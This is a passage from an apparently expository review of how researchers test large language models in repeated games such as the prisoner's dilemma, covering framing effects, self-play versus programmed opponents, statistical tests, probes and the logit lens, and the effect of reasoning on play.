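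Affonso sorts the models into types by these two numbers. A "strict reciprocator" cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. If the second figure is below 3%, the model can count as a "grudge-holder", which Affonso compares to grim trigger. But tit-for-tat would also count as a grudge-holder, because it never cooperates after a defection, even though it cooperates again as soon as the other player does. Gemini 3 Flash, with 83.6% and 0.3%, could be following either rule. How often it cooperates after a round in which it defected and the other player cooperated would help distinguish the two, but that figure is missing.

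The 3% cut-off also separates models based on very few decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated after one of 243 defections (0.4%), and Claude Opus 4.5 after seven of 172 (4.1%). GPT-4.1 is below the cut-off at 1.5%, but the table of results lists it as a strict reciprocator.

Testers can also compare a whole sequence of moves with a list of known rules. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) did this for three older models, which played against random opponents with different chances of cooperating. All three rarely defected first, and their behaviour differed most when the opponent cooperated more than half the time. Han and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. Most of the play labelled tit-for-tat fitted the rule only approximately. Because the closest rule on the list may still fit poorly, a tester who reports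 labels should also report how many moves contradict them.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested whether models change their strategies sensibly. They started with a neutral prompt that left out the game's usual language, then varied the payoffs, the chance of another round and the framing. All five models did well on many of the tasks, but none was consistent on all of them. A model that adapts correctly to a longer expected game may still respond badly to new payoffs or a new frame, so each kind of change needs its own test.

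The researchers also entered the inferred strategies in tournaments against each other. Once a rule has been estimated, a short program can play it against any opponent without further calls to the model. The program will match the model only if the rule includes everything the model's choice depends on. For example, a rule based on the last round can't capture a choice that depends on a defection from five rounds ago.

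A model's record of past play is limited to the rounds included in its prompt. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a repeated dilemma in which the prompt shows only the ten most recent rounds. An opponent's single defection drops out of the prompt after ten rounds, so a model might appear to forgive it only because it is no longer shown.

### Fixed opponents and self-play

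GPT-4 always cooperated with its own copy, so the games provided no evidence of how it would respond to a defection. This is the main weakness of self-play. A framing change that made GPT-4 more forgiving would have had no visible effect.

A programmed opponent avoids this problem, but the choice of program affects what the test measures. Tit-for-tat copies the model's previous move, so if new wording changes the model's moves, the opponent's moves change too. Programs that always cooperate, always defect or toss a coin ignore the model's moves, which makes them better for measuring its direct response to a wording. Tit-for-tat shows how play develops when the opponent reacts to that response.

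In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier audit of persona layouts to compare the two approaches directly. For each change of layout, they measured the shift in cooperation against each of four programs (tit-for-tat and the three just mentioned) and averaged the sizes of the four shifts, ignoring direction. They then compared this average with the size of the shift in self-play. The table gives both in percentage points. The last column shows the self-play figure minus the average for the four programs, with a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation between runs.

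| Change from a paragraph to | Model | Programs | Self-play | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet list | GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | +48.1 (32.7 to 62.2) |
| Bullet list | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | +46.2 (37.6 to 52.9) |
| Bullet list | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | +28.7 (19.0 to 38.7) |
| Bullet list | DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | −8.7 (−10.8 to −6.6) |
| Table | GPT-5.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 | −57.8 (−60.2 to −55.6) |
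| Table | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.9 | 14.3 | −28.6 (−34.1 to −22.3) |
| Table | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 | 36.0 | +28.6 (19.2 to 38.4) |
| Table | DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5 | 7.7 | +2.2 (−5.0 to 12.1) |

Self-play enlarged the effect of the bullet list on three models and hid much of the effect of the table on GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A tester who used only self-play would have concluded that GPT-5.2 plays the same way with a paragraph as with a table, although its cooperation with the programs changed by 59 points on average.

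Although retaliation between copies can explain how self-play enlarges an effect, it can't explain GPT-5.2's results with the table. The earlier audit implies that with this layout GPT-5.2 defected in practically every round against the program that always cooperates. In self-play, it cooperated in 97% of rounds. If that average covers ten rounds, it must have cooperated in at least 70% of first rounds, before it had seen any moves. Something besides the opponent's behaviour must therefore have differed between the two settings. The wording is one possible cause, since the history calls the other player "other agent" in self-play and "opponent" against a program. A clean comparison would use the same prompt for both.

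The prompt should also give the same information about the opponent's identity in every framing. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* reports that when the opponent's choices were correlated with their own, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. Telling a model that it faces a copy of itself may therefore raise cooperation by suggesting that both will make the same choice.

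### New words and a new record of play

Ye and colleagues also changed how the game was worded and how its history was presented. In the moralised version, players choose whether to "cooperate fairly" or exploit the other person. The risk version describes cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding. They presented the history as a table or as prose, with or without summary statistics. The next table shows the effects in self-play, in percentage points. The first two columns give the change from the standard wording, and the last gives the largest gap between any two presentations of the history.

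| Model | Moralised | Risk | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 | +4.7 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | +3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 | −7.5 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2 | −6.7 | 1.0 |

The moralised wording had a large effect only on GPT-5.2. The risk version wrongly describes cooperation as safer, so it is not a fair change of frame. Cooperation yields 0 or 3 and defection yields 1 or 5, so defection has the better worst case and the better best case. A model that cooperates more under the risk version may be relying on the description rather than the numbers.

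The table also shows that a small change can be statistically significant when a larger one is not. Claude's 3.3-point change passed the researchers' test for a difference that chance would rarely produce, but Gemini's 13.8-point gap did not. Each comparison had the same number of runs, so Gemini's play must have varied much more from run to run. Its result is too uncertain to count as evidence for or against an effect of the history's format.

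### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose a model plays 100 one-shot games with each of two wordings and cooperates in 70 with the first and 55 with the second. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.068,

or about 6.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed gap. Here the gap is 15 points and the interval runs from about 2 to 28. The wording probably has some effect, but it could be negligible or very large. Four times as many games would halve the standard error, and an interval from 10 to 20 would take about 700 games per wording.

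This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, but rounds of a repeated game are not. Suppose the 100 decisions per wording come from ten games of ten rounds, and the model either cooperates throughout a game or defects throughout. Each game then contains only one independent decision. If the underlying cooperation rates are 70% and 55%, the standard error of the gap is 21 points, which is larger than the 15-point gap.

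Real play usually falls between these extremes. The simplest solution is to calculate one cooperation rate for each game and treat the game, not the round, as the unit of analysis. In self-play, the rate should cover both players, because their moves affect each other. Ye and colleagues took this approach, with 30 runs per condition. The interval around GPT-5.2's 75-point shift ran from 62 to 88, so an experiment of this size can easily miss a 10-point shift in a model whose play varies.

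Comparing many versions can also make chance differences look like real shifts. If a tester measures the rate for one prompt ten times, the highest and lowest results will differ by about three standard errors on average. With a standard error of 2.5 points, that is nearly 8 points, as much as Claude Haiku 4.5's whole range across the ten payoff scales. Chance also inflates the largest of several gaps, such as those in the history column above.

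A permutation test takes this into account without a formula for the standard error. In an invented example, five games with one wording have cooperation rates of 90, 80, 100, 70 and 90%, and five with another have 60, 50, 80, 40 and 70%. The averages are 86% and 60%, a gap of 26 points. If the wording made no difference, any five of the ten rates would be equally likely to fall under the first wording. Of the 252 ways to choose five games out of ten, 10 produce a gap of at least 26 points in either direction, so chance would produce such a gap about 4% of the time.

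With more games, a program shuffles the labels several thousand times instead of listing every arrangement. For ten versions, it calculates the gap between the highest and lowest averages after each shuffle and compares these gaps with the real one. It has to shuffle whole games, because shuffling single rounds would treat rounds from the same game as independent. If the games also differ in language or opponent, the program should only swap labels between games that share both.

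Testers who make several comparisons also need a stricter threshold, because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Ye and colleagues used Holm's method. Four presentations of the history give six pairs to compare, so the smallest of the six p-values has to be below 5% divided by six, the next below 5% divided by five, and so on until one misses its threshold. Testers who calculate four conditional chances for every version face the same problem, and should decide before the experiment which of the four is the main result.

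### Running the same prompt twice

A statistical test only covers the variation that occurs within an experiment. The provider of a commercial model may update it between runs, or a program may build two supposedly identical prompts differently. To detect this, the tester runs the baseline prompt again under a second label, as if it were a new version. The difference between the two baseline results is a noise floor, and a framing effect of similar size isn't convincing. Alternating the versions throughout the experiment, instead of finishing one before starting the next, keeps a change in the model from being mistaken for an effect of the wording.

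In the layout experiment, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of self-play rounds when the persona was written as a paragraph. The wording experiment used the same paragraph, and the moralised version raised cooperation by 19.3 points, so the rate with the standard wording was at most 80.7%. If the layout experiment also used the standard wording, two supposedly identical conditions differed by at least 17 points, nearly as much as the moralised wording changed cooperation. The default prompts may have differed in some way that Ye and colleagues don't describe. A repeated baseline would have settled the question.

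### Showing that a change made no difference

Failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that two versions are equivalent. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the experiment, the tester names the largest shift that would be too small to matter, say 10 points in either direction. The versions count as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those limits. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two tests, one for each limit, with a 5% error rate each.)

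If a model cooperates in 60 of 100 independent games with one wording and 58 of 100 with the other, the 90% interval for the gap runs from −9 to 13 points. The test fails, although the rates are only 2 points apart. With 400 games per wording and the same rates, the interval runs from −4 to 8 points and the test succeeds.

The margin should depend on the claim. Ye and colleagues recommend stronger audits for results meant to explain a social mechanism or guide policy than for exploratory work. In both papers, they ask researchers to record in advance the claim, the planned changes and the criteria for preserving the claim. A fall in cooperation from 95% to 80% is harmless to the claim that a model cooperates more often than not, but it matters for the claim that punishment raises cooperation by 10 points. An equivalence test on the cooperation rate doesn't establish that the model still follows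 the same rule, so reciprocity needs its own margin and its own test.

### One version of one model at a time

Cooperation rates among the 25 models in Affonso's experiment ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, so a single average would be a poor summary. A model's developer isn't a reliable predictor of its rate either, since OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%.

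Successive versions of a model also differ greatly. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5% and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. Affonso describes Google's models as moving in the opposite direction, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but the rate fell to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 20 points below Gemini 3 Pro. Versions differ in a similar way when prompts call for a particular attitude. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), aggressive strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.09 for cooperation with cooperative opponents, on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.63.

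A new version of a model can cooperate about as often overall as the old one and still play differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 69.0% and 70.9% of the time overall, but 32.2% and 58.9% of the time in the tenth and last round. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. Testers who announce the number of rounds should therefore report the last round separately.

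Comparisons between models are only fair if the models faced the same opponents. In Affonso's experiment, the smaller models played against each other as well as against programs, but frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 played only against programs. From the second round onwards, 72% of Opus's decisions followed cooperation by its opponent, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Because Opus reciprocates, this gave it more occasions to cooperate.

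The conditional rates allow a rough correction for differences in opponents' moves. Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, which gives an overall rate of 68%. Haiku's rates were 68.5% and 5.1%, which give 37% overall. With the same conditional rates but Opus's mix of opponents' moves, Haiku would have cooperated 51% of the time, and the gap between the two models would shrink from about 31 percentage points to 17. The correction is imperfect because tit-for-tat and similar opponents cooperate more with a player who cooperates, so Opus's favourable mix was partly a result of its own cooperation.

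The frontier models also played each game against each program only once, so their figures are much less precise. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate is about 20 points wide (25.6% to 45.9%), compared with 6 points for Gemini 3 Flash, one of the smaller models.

Affonso randomised the letters for the moves and the order of the options, but did not run the planned tests of cover stories, goals and personas at scale. The rates therefore measure how each model plays under one style of prompt, not how far its play would shift under another. Researchers will need to test the successors of these models for both.

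## Finding where the failure lies

A player who picks the worse move may have misread the payoffs, misjudged the opponent or compared the options wrongly. The player may also have done all three correctly and still picked the worse move. A tester can't tell which from the move alone, but can ask about each step separately. With open-weight models, researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes while producing its answer.

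### One question for each step

The single-round prisoner's dilemma is a poor game for this purpose, because defection is the best move even if the player is wrong about what the opponent will do. The test needs a game in which the best move depends on what the opponent does, such as the following one.

| Your payoff | Other player picks Circle | Other player picks Square |
|---|---|---|
| You pick Circle | 2 | 6 |
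| You pick Square | 5 | 3 |

Suppose the opponent is a program that picks Circle 70% of the time, and the prompt shows ten earlier rounds in which it picked Circle seven times. Square then earns 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4 points on average, and Circle earns 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2. Square is the better move whenever the chance of Circle is above 50%.

| Step | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
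| Read the payoffs | How many points do you get if you pick Circle and the other player picks Square? | 6 |
| Form a belief | How likely is the other player to pick Circle next? | About 70% |
| Respond to a known move | The other player will pick Circle. Which move earns you more? | Square |
| Respond to a known probability | The other player picks Circle 70% of the time. Which move earns you more on average? | Square |
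| Act | Which move do you pick? | Square |

Each question needs its own conversation, with the same rules and history. If the model has just written that the opponent favours Circle, that sentence is in the prompt when the model picks a move and may change its choice. Three of the correct answers are "Square", so the tester should also run the set with the two names swapped.

The tester should compare the model's choice with its stated belief as well as with the truth. Suppose the model puts the chance of Circle at 40%, when the correct figure is 70%, and picks Circle. Its belief is wrong, but its choice follows from that belief, because at 40% Circle earns 4.4 points on average and Square earns 3.8. If the model gives the correct 70% and still picks Circle, the error occurred after it formed the belief.

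Running all five questions under each frame shows which step a new wording affects. If a story about friends lowers the model's stated chance of Circle from 70% to 40% and the model switches to Circle, the story has changed the model's expectations. If the first four answers stay correct and only the choice changes, the story may have given the model another goal, or the model may be reacting to the words themselves. A new wording can also make the model misread the payoffs, as when GPT-4o in Ong's study replaced a printed payoff with the textbook one.

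Correct answers show that a model can carry out each step when asked, but it may skip some when it only has to choose. Researchers have looked for these steps in the model's internal activity while it makes an ordinary choice.

### Beliefs in answers and in internal activity

Sobotka and colleagues looked for failures in how Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B turn observations into beliefs and beliefs into actions. The models played repeated two-by-two games against an opponent with fixed move probabilities, a three-player poker game, and a word game in which one player secretly lacks the key word.

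The researchers measured the model's stated and internal beliefs. For stated beliefs, they asked the model questions, such as how likely the opponent was to play each move. For internal beliefs, they recorded the numbers inside the model just before it answered with a move. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum that predicts the truth from those numbers, and tested it on games they had not used for fitting.

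In four of the five tasks, the model's internal beliefs were closer to the truth than its stated ones. The exception was the secret word, which needed a cruder readout. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of games with known answers, while the model had to state its beliefs without such training.

A probe might also compute the answer itself instead of finding one the model has computed. To check this, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula to the payoffs and moves printed in the prompt. This formula performed near chance on the game's equilibrium and the opponent's type, so the model must have done some of the inference itself. But it predicted the opponent's move probabilities nearly as well as the probe did, because estimating them takes little more than counting past moves.

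The models' beliefs were harder to read when they required several inferences. In one experiment, the opponent was one of two types. When the prompt gave each type's move probabilities, the probe identified the type in more than 75% of games for the larger models. When each type had separate probabilities for red and blue rounds, that share fell below 65%. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs and the model had to derive the probabilities, accuracy was sometimes close to chance.

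But the larger models picked the best response most often in that last condition, 94% of the time for Llama and 86% for Qwen. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that they may have responded directly to the history and the payoffs without working out the opponent's type. A correct move therefore doesn't prove that the model formed the belief the tester had in mind.

Long histories caused further trouble. The opponent's middle moves were harder to recover from Llama's internal activity than the first and latest ones. Llama's internal beliefs also responded less and less to new evidence, and by round 10 the correlation between their changes and those required by probability theory had fallen to less than half its initial value. A tester should therefore ask the model for its beliefs after both short and long histories.

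### From belief to move

Sobotka and colleagues tested the next link by calculating the best response to each belief and comparing its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The best response to the internal belief had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of the two-by-two games.

That figure makes the failure look more uniform than it is, because it counts every possible gain, however small. The researchers measured play by the probabilities the model gave to the two moves. A model that gives the better move a probability of 0.95 earns slightly less on average than a player who always picks it, so the game counts as one where the model could have gained.

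Llama closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect play, while the best response to its internal belief would have closed about 97%. Llama wouldn't need any hidden insight to make this gain, since a count of past moves predicts the opponent almost as well as the probe does. Responding to the models' stated beliefs also earned more than their own play. This is stronger evidence that the failure comes after the belief is formed, because the stated beliefs are the models' own answers.

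The researchers then tried changing the belief to see whether the move would change too. Adding the probe's direction to the internal activity shifted play towards what the new belief called for in about 70% of trials of the two-by-two games, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the belief into the prompt affected play much more, but it didn't consistently raise payoffs. Supplying a good belief was not enough, which suggests that the failure lies in comparing payoffs or making the final choice, where the bias towards one letter also interferes.

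The weak effect of the internal change is harder to interpret, because the model may make little use of an accurate belief, or it may use a richer representation that the probe captures only in part. Sobotka and colleagues do not establish where in the computation the failure occurs.

### A business story and a third move

Sobotka and colleagues repeated part of the study with Lorè and Heydari's story about two chief executives, changed so that the two meet regularly. The payoffs and history were the same as in the plain game. As in that game, the models' internal beliefs were more accurate than their stated ones, accuracy fell as the inference became harder, and beliefs drifted away from correct updating. But the smaller models estimated the opponent's move probabilities much less accurately under the business story. The researchers suggest that the irrelevant wording leaves the smaller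 models less capacity for the inference. A tester who saw only these models' moves could mistake a failure to track the opponent for a change in willingness to cooperate.

They conclude that neither gap they found is an artefact of the abstract wording. The evidence supports this for the gap between observation and belief. However, they did not compare payoffs under the business story, so they have not shown that the gap between belief and action persists there.

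They did compare payoffs for a newer commercial model, GPT-5.4 mini, using its stated beliefs. With two moves per player, responding to those beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games, so the gap had largely closed. With three moves, the share rose to 28.1%. Random guessing would also be wrong more often with three moves, but its error rate would rise by only a third, from one half to two thirds, while this share more than tripled. A model that passes a stepwise test in a two-by-two game may therefore fail in a slightly larger one.

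### Looking for the word "Cooperate" inside a model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked why the word "Cooperate" had such a strong effect in their prompt ladder. A language model processes text in layers, and only the last layer's output becomes word probabilities. The logit lens, their main instrument, applies the same conversion to earlier layers, as if processing ended there. They used it on prisoner's dilemma prompts with an invented history of mutual defection and compared the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect".

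In Llama-3-8B, the first 24 of 32 layers favoured "Defect". The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.95 near the end before the last layer lowered it to 0.39. The researchers call the late rise a "cooperative override". The next table compares the lens results for three models with how they played. The last column gives the distance from equilibrium when the models reasoned first, where 0 means both players always defected and 2 means both always cooperated.

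| Model | Late peak for "Cooperate" | Final value | Cooperation, immediate answers | Distance after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.39 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.97 | 0.82 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.97 | 0.59 | 100% | 0.29 |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim that the final values rank the models in the same order as their cooperation after reasoning. But they read Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, when it means almost constant defection. The model with the highest final value therefore cooperated least after reasoning. The final values fit the immediate answers better, which makes sense because the lens measures the model's leaning before it writes anything.

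The lens also leaves out every word except the two moves. In the researchers' printed examples, Llama-3-8B would have continued with "Please respond with your answer". The lens therefore compares two words that the model was not about to write, although the comparison may still indicate which move the model leans toward.

The researchers next intervened in Llama-3-8B's internal activity. They had earlier calculated a direction in this activity from contrasting prompts. Now they fixed the activity along that direction at chosen values, in one layer and at the last position of the prompt. As they raised the value from −30 to +30, the probability of "Cooperate" rose at every step, from 0 to 0.93, and the model still wrote fluent text. Random directions, which they tested with a broader method, had only erratic effects.

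This shows that the component can control the two-word comparison in these prompts, but not that it normally makes the model cooperate. When the researchers recalculated the direction from fresh prompts, they got a nearly unrelated one, and fixing the activity along the new direction had little effect. In the stag hunt, strengthening the original direction moved the model towards the hare, the less cooperative choice, so it can hardly represent cooperation in general.

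There is some evidence that the wording causes the late rise, but it is incomplete. The rise disappeared when the moves were called "Circle" and "Square", which fits this explanation. But removing only the name of the game barely changed the rise, even though it took Llama-3-8B from 2% to 100% cooperation when the model always gave its most likely word. Something that the lens didn't capture must explain that change in cooperation.

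A closer test would copy the component's value from a "Circle" prompt into the matching "Cooperate" prompt. If cooperation then fell about as much as it does after renaming, the component would account for the effect of the words. This test would use values that occur in normal play, whereas values such as −30 and +30 may push the model into states it never otherwise reaches.

### Forty-eight unfamiliar games

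If the word "Cooperate" merely suppressed the models' ability to find the equilibrium, they should find it once the word is gone. The 48 random games test this by using neutral names. In 12 of the games both players had a dominant move, and in another 12 only one player did. Another 12 had two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and in the last 12 the only equilibrium was one in which both players randomise.

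Lekeas and Stamatopoulos counted a model as close to equilibrium if its distance was at most 0.1. In games with dominant moves, this threshold allows each player to pick the wrong move in about 5% of rounds. Qwen2.5-72B met the threshold in 42% of the games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. No model came near the threshold in the games that require randomising.

These scores mix several kinds of failure. A player who randomises sensibly can miss the standard by chance over 50 rounds, and repetition can make cooperation reasonable in the social dilemmas. Neither explanation applies to one of the games. Each cell lists player A's payoff, then player B's, and the moves are numbered because their names varied.

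| | B picks 1 | B picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A picks 1 | 1, 0 | 4, 5 |
| A picks 2 | 8, 0 | 9, 6 |

Move 2 is dominant for both players, and when both play it, each gets the highest payoff in the table. A player who is generous, wants to win or is planning for later rounds would also have reason to pick it. Both Qwen models picked it every time, and Llama-3-8B nearly always did. Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.68 implies that it picked the wrong move in roughly a quarter to a third of its decisions. The stepwise questions would show whether it misread the table, compared the payoffs wrongly or favoured a name or position.

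Lekeas and Stamatopoulos nevertheless conclude that a circuit triggered by words, "rather than missing competence", suppresses equilibrium play. The results from the random games suggest that both explanations are partly right. The words raise cooperation in the named dilemma, but removing them doesn't reveal a general skill at finding equilibria.

### Following a decision through written reasoning

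When a model reasons in writing, researchers can also interrupt it with questions. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, researchers had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each against one of five programs. After every sentence of its reasoning, they asked which kind of opponent the model was facing and which move it would pick.

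The table gives the results as percentages, before any reasoning and after all of it. The cooperation column follows from the column before it, because defection is the best response to the first three programs and cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat. Against grim trigger, the best response depends on whether the model has already defected.

| Opponent | Identified correctly | Probability of the best move | Probability of cooperating |
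|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 → 88 | 27 → 83 | 73 → 17 |
| Always defects | 91 → 96 | 34 → 94 | 66 → 6 |
| Random | 0 → 26 | 32 → 87 | 68 → 13 |
| Grim trigger | 10 → 21 | 41 → 88 | |
| Tit-for-tat | 49 → 51 | 71 → 35 | 71 → 35 |

Before reasoning, the model usually recognised the program that always defects but still leaned towards cooperating with it. It was failing to act on a correct belief, and reasoning fixed this. Against the random program, the model ended up with the best move but usually had the wrong belief about its opponent.

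The last column gives a simpler explanation for why reasoning seemed to help against four opponents and hurt against tit-for-tat. The model leaned towards cooperation with all four opponents in that column before reasoning, and towards defection against all four afterwards. Its good start against tit-for-tat was therefore not a sign of insight. The high score against grim trigger probably has a similar cause, since defection is the best response to that program once the model has defected against it.

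In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had been right earlier in its reasoning. Part of the difficulty is that, after ten rounds of mutual defection, the history in the prompt looks the same for tit-for-tat as for a program that always defects. Cooperating once would help to tell them apart, but the model would lose 1 point if the opponent always defects. A tester should not count a belief as wrong if the prompt doesn't contain enough information to settle the question.

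The number of points each error loses matters too. Given the prompt's 70% chance of another round, a single defection against tit-for-tat loses only a tenth of a point on average, but the table counts it as a complete failure. Constant defection loses more, since its expected total is 7.3 points compared with 10 for steady cooperation.

Shifts in the stated belief tended to come before shifts in the intended move, and removing a sentence often changed the model's predictions for later sentences. This suggests that the written reasoning had some influence on the decision. But something else could have changed the belief first and the move later, so the order alone isn't proof.

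The researchers also used a lens to look for ideas the model didn't write down. In 74% of rounds, words such as "exploit" were among the top 20 candidates at some point but never appeared in the text. With 20 candidates at every position of a long text, a word can easily be among them by chance. The researchers propose removing such concepts from the model's internal activity and checking whether its play changes, which would better test whether the concepts matter.

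### Reasoning before answering

A tester can also switch reasoning on and off. Bin Tareaf's instruction to reason step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 percentage points and cut each copy's score over ten rounds from 30 points to about 10. These results don't show whether cooperating or defecting was the mistake. The reasoning may have led the model to defect because defection is dominant in a single round, or it may have left out the value of reciprocity over ten rounds.

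How the prompt asks for reasoning can also matter. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared three such requests in the named prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the distance from mutual defection. If both players cooperate equally often, half that distance is the cooperation rate.

| Request | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with one word | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
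| Think step by step first | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| You may reason privately first | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

Llama-3-70B always cooperated when it answered immediately, almost never after thinking step by step, and perhaps half the time when told it may reason privately. Results for the private reasoning request varied widely between runs, but Llama-3-70B's gap between the two reasoning requests is large. The word "privately" could suggest secrecy, and "may" makes the reasoning optional, so the requests differ in content as well as in how much reasoning they produce. The prompt also stated that mutual defection is the equilibrium, which a model that reasons can repeat.

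More reasoning doesn't always bring play closer to an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, all four models played an equilibrium when they answered immediately, but Llama-3-8B's distance from equilibrium rose from 0 to 0.29 with step-by-step thinking and to 0.54 with private reasoning. Reasoning also doesn't reliably help the group, as o1-mini's free-riding showed. But it may have helped R1-Distill find the correct threshold in the altered ultimatum game.

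None of these comparisons shows whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive to wording, because that requires at least two wordings, each tested with and without reasoning. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran their ladder only with immediate answers, but Ong's experiment with GPT-4o included all four conditions. In the version with swapped payoffs, replacing the prison story with neutral wording shifted the answers by 65 points with reasoning and not at all without it. Wording therefore had a larger effect when the model reasoned, but the experiment's weaknesses make this result only suggestive.

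The test also needs a game with a clear right answer, such as the altered dilemma in which defection is best for everyone. The invented figures below show the percentage of correct choices.

| | "Cooperate" and "Defect" | "Circle" and "Square" | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 40 | 80 | 40 points |
| With reasoning | 90 | 95 | 5 points |

Here, reasoning reduces the effect of the wording and improves play. But a model that defects whenever it reasons would also do well in the ordinary dilemma and show no effect of wording. The tester therefore still has to run the opposite version, in which cooperation is best for everyone.

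A built-in switch, like the one in the Qwen3 models, is the cleanest way to vary the reasoning because it leaves the tester's wording unchanged. If a model has no switch, the tester should try several requests for reasoning and report the results for each separately. The tester should also save the written reasoning and check its payoffs against the prompt, since a wrong payoff can reveal an error in the first step that can't be seen from the final move.

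## What a shift in play shows about grasp of the game

In Lorè and Heydari's experiment, the story affected the play of every model. They took this as a lapse in rational behaviour and suggested that language models are unfit for strategic interaction. Such shifts can seem to show even more, namely that a model does not grasp the game it is playing. The argument for that conclusion has five steps:

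1. Two descriptions have the same payoff structure.
2. The model plays them differently, by more than chance would explain.
3. Its choice therefore depends on something other than the payoff structure.
4. A player who grasps the game chooses by the payoff structure alone.
5. The model therefore does not grasp the game.

Grasping a game here means knowing the payoffs for each combination of moves and being able to work out which move best serves a given aim.

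A tester can check steps 1 and 2 directly. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) did this by reversing the order of the options in card games. The reversal changed 21% of decisions for a Qwen model, 27% for OLMo and 19% for Mistral, while noise alone would have changed at most 1%.

Step 3 is sound but claims little. Suppose a model's leaning towards cooperation is the sum of two parts:

leaning = a × (points gained or lost by cooperating) + b × (friendliness of the story)

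If a model's play shifts between two stories with the same payoffs, then b, the effect of the story, is not zero. The shift doesn't show whether a, the effect of the payoffs, is zero. To measure a, the tester has to change the payoffs and keep the story the same.

The argument fails at step 4, which holds only for a player who wants nothing but points and whose expectations don't depend on the wording. A player can fully understand the prisoner's dilemma and still refuse to betray a friend. In Robinson and Burden's experiment, models often recognised the game behind a story and sometimes called it a prisoner's dilemma in their explanations. Their decisions varied just as much across the stories where they recognised the game as across the others. Naming a game doesn't prove that a model grasps it, but if failure to recognise the game had caused the shifts, recognition should have reduced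 them.

A shift in play can still be evidence that a model doesn't grasp the game, and the strength of that evidence depends on the change in framing. In an invented example, half of all models grasp a game. A story about friends shifts the play of 60% of the models that grasp it and 80% of those that don't, so a shift lowers the chance that a model grasps the game only from 50% to 43%. Reordering two neutral names shifts the play of 10% of the models that grasp it and 60% of those that don't, so a shift lowers the chance from 50% to 14%.

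A wrong payoff in the model's reasoning is more direct evidence, as is a move that is worse for everyone.

### Steady play and altered payoffs

A player that always cooperates won't shift when the wording changes. Huynh and colleagues count Mistral's stability across languages among their main findings, but a player that ignored the payoffs could be just as stable.

Rewording a game and changing its payoffs therefore test different things, and a model can pass either test and fail the other. The table gives one reported result for each combination.

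| | Altered payoffs change play | Altered payoffs change play little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewording changes play little or not at all** | Gemma 4, with reasoning, in matching pennies: when a changed prize favoured one move, it chose that move in all 40 replies to 65 of 72 versions of the prompt | Mistral-Nemo, answering immediately: it chose "cooperate" in every first round, with or without the game's name, before and after the payoffs were swapped |
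| **Rewording changes play a lot** | GPT-4: it cooperated in 0% of prisoner's dilemmas with a business rival and 99% with a friend, but with the rival it went from 0% to 100% when the game became the harmony game | GPT-3.5: it cooperated 24 points more with a friend than with a rival in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 10 or 11 points more in the harmony game than in the dilemma |

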